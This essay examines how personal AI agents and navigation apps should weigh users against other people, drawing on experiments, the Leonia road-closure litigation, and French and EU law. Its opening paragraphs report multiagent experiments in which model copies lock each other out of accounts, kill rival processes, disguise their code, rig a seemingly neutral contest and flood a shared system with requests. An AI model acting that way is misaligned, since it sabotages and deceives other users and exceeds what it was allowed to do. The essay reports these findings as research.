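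Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an open conflict between three copies of a model. Each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. In every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a competitor's.

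With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never ended. More capable models were not consistently more peaceful, and some locked the others out before negotiating. Better communication could not have given all three users what they wanted, so a truce meant that agents stopped and asked a human, or that some of them abandoned their orders.

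In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers conceded. One agent had looked for a test that would appear neutral but favour its own language. Its user might consider this good service, but the other two users lost a contest they didn't know about.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity began asking for access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic presents this as a failure of similar agents, and similarity certainly made it worse, but it also looks like a social dilemma. An agent that asks more often than the others presumably gets more access, but when all of them do it, hardly any work gets done. Replacing half of the agents with a different model might not help if the new agents were also trying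 to get their own jobs done.

### What a user would accept from an agent that yields

To resolve real conflicts, some personal agents will have to give way, and their users will have to accept this. No experiment described here tested whether people keep using an agent that sometimes sacrifices their interests. The closest evidence is about how much control people want to hand over and what they do when they set an agent's generosity themselves.

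People seem reluctant to let an AI agent make the final decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiations between several people, 44% of participants preferred an AI adviser. Only 19% preferred an agent that made proposals for them, although it produced the largest gains. Those who chose the adviser said they wanted to stay in control. An agent that gave way to others without asking its user would probably be even less popular.

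In an experiment by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), agents that people programmed in advance paid into a common fund in more rounds than people who played for themselves. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* describes the game, which 460 people played in groups of four, with 40 coins each. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay 80 coins into the fund or face a 50% chance of losing whatever its members had kept. People who used an agent couldn't change it during the game.

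But generous agents were not always effective. When players could choose among five amounts each round, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, significantly more than the groups with agents. Payments within the groups were also less equal when agents made them. With only three amounts, groups with agents at first overpaid by 12 coins on average, then came very close to the target after the owners saw the result and reprogrammed their agents. People may therefore accept an agent that gives something up, provided they can correct it when it gives too much.

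Users may also expect too little of other people's agents. In an earlier version of this game, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated to agents, yet participants wrongly believed that agents would contribute less. A user who believes this has little reason to let their own agent contribute first.

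The law may require an agent to be more loyal than some users would want. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent told to buy a record player for under $500. It finds the same model at two shops and chooses the more expensive one because that shop has promised to help end animal cruelty. The user gets the record player within budget, but the choice conflicts with the duty of loyalty in agency law, which governs people who act for others. The obvious solution is for the agent to ask the user first. A driver who has agreed to give up two minutes to ease traffic can't complain of disloyalty when the agent chooses a route that is two minutes slower.

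An agent also has to satisfy the people on the other side. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples in the UK and the US to rate how appropriate different ways of dividing money were when chosen by a person or by a language model acting for that person. People judged the model's offers more harshly, although the most common judgements were the same for both, and they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a human. An agent that bargains hard may therefore lose its user goodwill as well as the deal.

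However, a visible promise to cooperate can backfire. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between a committed agent, which can only cooperate, and a flexible one, which can cooperate or cheat. Some people are selfish, and the rest are happy to cooperate if they expect the same in return, but nobody can tell who is who. Committed agents solve this problem for two cooperative people, because each can see that the other's agent won't cheat. But selfish people keep the flexible agent and take advantage of the committed ones.

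Selfish people therefore do better, so in the model they become more common. Eventually there are too few cooperative people for a committed agent to be worth having, and nobody uses one. The model is theoretical and assumes two fixed types of people, so it can't predict how quickly real users would give up, but it does show a weakness in any agent that always yields. Wang and colleagues similarly found that students cooperated more with a fair agent than with one that always kept its promises.

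In Ao and Wu's model, demand for committed agents can survive if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is uncommitted. In one possible outcome, everyone uses a committed agent and nobody loses by it, although other outcomes still favour the selfish. The owner of a computing budget or a booking site could enforce such a rule by admitting only agents that take their turn. A city can't easily do the same on a public road, so if every other agent gave up two minutes when asked, a driver whose agent never gave way would have the fastest trip every morning.

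## Who decides what the system optimises

Somebody has to decide what traffic on public roads should be optimised for, and a navigation company, a town and a national government each count different people's interests. The town of Leonia, New Jersey, tried to override the routes set by navigation apps, but the state overruled it.

### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to Manhattan, and drivers had cut through the town for decades. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief blamed apps such as Waze for steering thousands of cars a day into a town with 18 police officers. In January 2018, Leonia closed most of its streets at rush hour to outsiders with no business there. The penalty was $200 or up to 15 days in jail, according to *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018), a judge's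 opinion in the lawsuit that followed.

The apps began to show the streets as off-limits to non-residents. This was probably more useful to such a small police force than the fines were. But local shops complained of losing customers, and WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that the town had to plan clearer signs.

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove through Leonia to work, sued the town, and the state's transport department joined the case. In August 2018, Bariso struck down the closures because they affected a state road and the department had not approved them. According to CBS News, Leonia had to take down its signs and tell Waze and the other apps that the streets were open again.

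Leonia rewrote the rules and asked the state to approve them, but the state refused in 2020. An appeal court upheld the refusal in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2022). According to the ruling, the state had counted the traffic and concluded that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge through local streets did not explain Leonia's rush-hour patterns, a finding that retellings of the story tend to leave out. The state also expected the closures to create new traffic problems and hazards.

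Residents may still have had a real problem. The ruling has no dates for the counts, which may come from a later year than the one residents complained about, and the judges asked only whether the state's decision was reasonable. But Leonia's own case relied heavily on a traffic report from 1998, long before navigation apps. The case is safer to cite as a dispute over who controls local streets than as evidence of how apps affect a town.

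The legal test matters as much as the counts. Under New Jersey law, the state approves such a rule only if it serves "safety and the expedition of traffic". Leonia argued that towns may also regulate traffic for the health and welfare of the community. The state's test gives little weight to keeping a street quiet, so residents start at a disadvantage. But Rosa could not vote in Leonia, and a town that answers only to its residents has little reason to consider commuters.

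### Counting the people beside the road

Total travel time leaves out everyone who isn't travelling. Suppose road B in the two-road example runs through a village, and each car on it does as much harm to the villagers, through noise, danger and blocked driveways, as c minutes of delay would do to drivers. The marginal social cost of B is then 20 + 20b + c instead of 20 + 20b. Setting this equal to the 10 + 40a on A gives the best share of drivers for A:

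a = 1/2 + c/60

| Harm to villagers from each car on B | Best split, A / B | Minutes on A / on B | Drivers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 / 300 | 20.0 / 25.0 | 22.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 350 / 250 | 21.7 / 24.2 | 22.7 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 / 200 | 23.3 / 23.3 | 23.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 500 / 100 | 26.7 / 21.7 | 25.8 minutes |

If each car through the village does ten minutes' worth of harm, drivers who choose for themselves already produce the best pattern. A planner who counted only travel time would send another 100 cars through the village, which would save the drivers 500 minutes but do the villagers harm equivalent to 1,000. If each car does 20 minutes' worth of harm, too many cars take B even when drivers choose for themselves. The drivers on A now have to make the sacrifice, since each could save five minutes by going through the village.

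Nobody can calculate c from traffic data alone, because c depends on how much a community thinks drivers owe to the people who live beside the road. A company that minimises only travel time has in effect set c to zero.

Pollution is easier to estimate. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) reports the simulations of Milan, Rome and Florence in which navigation services concentrated traffic on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as more drivers followed a service. Beyond a certain share of drivers, which varied by city and service, the benefit usually levelled off or shrank. In Rome, four of the six services eventually produced 0.5 to 9% more emissions than if nobody had used them. A service that chose the greenest route for each driver showed similar trends, because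 a route stops being green when too many cars take it.

In the same simulations, when every driver in Milan followed one of the services, traffic moved towards highways and the edge of the city, which suggests that apps don't always push cars into side streets. This may help people in the centre, but those who live near the highways get more traffic and have no say in it either.

### French law on side streets

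France passed a law in 2021 that addresses Leonia's complaint. According to a report to the National Assembly by the deputies Maillart-Méhaignerie and Carrière, navigation services must not encourage heavy use of secondary roads not designed for intensive through traffic. They must also tell drivers about restrictions in low-emission zones and rank the routes they suggest by environmental impact.

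A decree of August 2022 set out the details. It mostly required apps to give users information, which did not prevent drivers from taking side streets. Apps had to show each route's greenhouse gas emissions as prominently as its travel time, and display messages encouraging people to walk, cycle, share cars or take public transport.

Pujol (2026) reports in *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?* that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decree a year later at the request of Coyote, a French maker of driving aids. The annulment did not repeal the law behind the decree, but the rule on secondary roads, as the deputies summarise it, has no threshold for "heavy use", so a town would struggle to show that an app had broken it.

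A town would also need evidence, and the 2021 law gave local transport authorities a right to relevant data from travel apps. However, the government could not easily reconcile this right with the rule that users must consent to sharing their data. The decree that puts the right into practice appeared only in December 2025 (Official Journal of the French Republic, 2025). It covers services based in France or outside the European Union, but not those based in other EU countries, such as Ireland.

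That gap follows from a general principle of EU law that an online service normally answers only to the country where it is based. Coyote relied on this principle in another case about a French ban on apps relaying users' warnings of certain roadside police checks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a press release on the judgment of 16 June, a country may impose such a ban on a foreign service if it is necessary and proportionate for a purpose such as public security. Except in urgent cases, the country must first notify the European Commission and ask the service's home country to act. The French court still has to decide whether the ban meets these conditions.

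A government that wanted to keep foreign apps off its side streets would presumably have to go through the same steps, and would find it harder to present a traffic jam as a threat to public security than a driver evading the police. But under the same judgment, a company whose algorithm decides whether, how and in what order to pass on users' information controls that information, and can't escape liability by saying that it came from users. The judgment concerns warnings, not routes, but it weakens any claim that an app only passes on information.

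### What EU rules ask of app makers

The EU also has its own rule for every provider of live traffic information, so no app can avoid it by moving to another member state. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022) has applied since 1 January 2025. According to its recitals, which explain its purpose, these services should "reflect the priorities of road authorities", for example as set out in traffic circulation plans. These are permanent schemes for guiding traffic where it regularly causes problems. A town could use one to mark the roads it wants through traffic to take.

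Annet van Veenendaal, who works for the Dutch national access point for mobility data, says in Intertraffic's *Real Time Traffic Info and socially desirable routes* that road authorities used to share their data with no guarantee that app makers would use it. She says the new regulation requires app makers to include the authorities' circulation plans, rules and restrictions in their services.

An app may be able to include a plan without following it. According to the recitals, app makers should use the plans so that drivers can get the relevant information, and an app could arguably do that by showing a notice beside a route that ignores the plan. Authorities don't have to make plans or digitise the ones they have. Their duties to share data also expand in stages, with the main roads defined first. The rule may therefore take longest to help small towns with narrow streets and no data department,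 which need it most.

Van Veenendaal isn't sure whether school streets belong in the regulation's category of restricted zones. Driving past a school is legal, but school streets could count as part of a circulation plan. After successful pilots, the Dutch ministry decided to give app makers data on school zones nationwide. This avoids the legal question but relies on the companies' goodwill.

### Cooperation and competition

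European authorities have mostly preferred persuading companies to imposing mandates. Van Veenendaal argues that persuasion works better because it requires each side to learn how the other works. The most ambitious attempt was the SOCRATES 2.0 project, which tested joint route advice. Its results were inconclusive, which Calvert and colleagues attribute mainly to problems in carrying out the trials.

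The project's design is still useful because it separates choosing the aim from calculating the routes. Authorities and companies agree on goals and measures at a "strategy table". A second body combines everyone's data into one picture of the traffic, a third carries out the measures, and a fourth checks whether they worked. A driver or resident with a complaint would at least know where the decision was made. But the partners at the table were road authorities, navigation companies and carmakers, so residents were represented only through the authorities.

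If such a scheme is voluntary, companies can also stay out or join only for the data, which helps them find faster routes for their own customers.

Operators have a good commercial reason to put their own customers first. An operator that controls half of the traffic and routes it for the public good gives its own customers 25-minute trips so that everyone else's take 20. If a third of those customers switch to a rival, the operator has lost them and the public benefit is gone too.

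The evaluation of the Amsterdam trial identified the same problem. Calvert and colleagues report that it concluded that most of the benefit of this kind of routing goes to vehicles outside the scheme. They also cite a warning that participating companies could become less competitive.

The best argument for compelling all navigation apps to route collectively is that no rival could then offer drivers a faster route, although drivers could still switch the app off. A dominant company has less to fear from rivals and could act alone, as Google did in its ten-city experiment. But it also faces little pressure to ask anyone's permission.

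### Whether drivers should know

Defenders of quietly redirecting drivers can point out that no navigation app promises the fastest route. Apps already weigh distance, tolls and awkward turns in ways few users see, and van Veenendaal notes that some drivers prefer a longer route that saves fuel or takes a more predictable time. Drivers can also ignore the advice. If everyone saves time on average and no single detour is noticeable, asking permission might only reduce the benefit. Commuters in Enschede agreed to take a slower road on 31% of the occasions when researchers openly asked them to.

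Users can ignore a route recommendation, but that freedom matters little if they wrongly think the recommendation is for their own benefit. When an app avoids a toll or a difficult junction, the choice is based on a guess about what the user wants. If it instead recommends one route to ease traffic on another, the choice serves other people, and a user who doesn't know this has no reason to check the alternative.

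The claim that everyone gains on average also depends on how the burden is shared. On the two roads, it is true only if drivers take turns. An app that steers traffic away from certain bottlenecks will keep redirecting the people who commute through them, while others get faster roads and never take a detour. Without a record of who gave up time, nobody, including the company, can tell whether the losses evened out.

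Secrecy may also weaken drivers' trust in the app. A driver who discovers that it sometimes puts other people first may later doubt its directions even when it is steering them away from a crash.

Most of these schemes don't need secrecy. Even private advice works when drivers know the policy behind it. Experiments can be open too. A company could announce that its app will favour routes that reduce congestion on some days over the next six months, without saying which days. Some drivers would switch to another app or turn the feature off, and the company would learn how many people object, which it couldn't learn from a secret experiment.

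With disclosure alone, drivers must either accept the policy or find another app. An opt-in lets them decline the policy and keep the app, but the most generous drivers bear the delay. If 282 of the 600 drivers opted in, matching Helsinki's compliance rate, each volunteer would lose 1.4 minutes compared with the user equilibrium, and each of the others would gain 2.7 minutes. An opt-out would probably bring in more drivers, though many would take part only because they never looked at the settings.

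A cap on the time a driver can lose for the benefit of others protects people who don't read settings. A limit of two minutes per trip still allows most of the collective saving, and gives drivers who find out afterwards less reason to be angry. The cap also has to apply to each person's total, because two minutes every morning adds up to about eight hours over a working year.

None of this helps the villagers beside road B, who never agreed to any terms of service. Drivers can't consent on their behalf, so a scheme that moves traffic from one street to another needs approval from someone who answers to both the residents and the drivers. A regional authority is better suited to this than a town, or than a company, whose users and neighbours can't vote on its algorithm. The authority could publish which roads the scheme protects and which receive the extra traffic, and let people appeal.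 Leonia's experience suggests that residents may still lose, particularly if the law requires the authority to consider only traffic, but a government can change the law.

It would be sensible to require disclosure and a cap for any deliberate detour, even a small one, and to require public approval as well once a scheme noticeably changes traffic on somebody's street. An opt-in makes most sense for longer detours, where the sacrifice is large enough that people should choose whether to make it.

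### Users, developers and everyone else

The same question applies more generally to AI assistants that act for one person. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these at the expense of another. A routing app that fills a village with cars to save its users a minute favours users over society. An app that lengthens trips to help its developer win a city contract favours the developer over the user.

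"Disproportionately" is the difficult word, but the two-road example at least lets us put numbers on it. At the system optimum, a driver on B gives up five minutes and spares the other drivers a total of five. That is a fair exchange only to someone who thinks a stranger's minute counts as much as their own, and many reasonable people don't. With a cap of two minutes, each driver on B gives up two minutes to spare the others eight. It is much easier to ask drivers for a sacrifice that saves others four times as much time as they lose, and this is a better reason for stopping short of the optimum than drivers' impatience.

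AI companies' published specifications deal with third parties mainly by limiting harm to them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others it interacts with. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec list preventing serious harm to users or others as one of the company's goals.

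Neither approach settles which route a personal assistant should recommend for a commute. One more car on road A delays each of the others by two seconds at most, which nobody would call serious harm, and being considerate doesn't obviously require a five-minute detour. An assistant following either document would probably recommend A unless its user or the company deploying it had chosen otherwise. Millions of assistants could each make the same recommendation and together produce the user equilibrium.

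A company can instruct its assistant to prefer routes that ease traffic. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict or adjust what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. A disclosed two-minute detour seems to fit within that limit. A driver who asks whether the suggested route is the fastest should still get a truthful answer, even if the driver then takes route A and some of the saving is lost.
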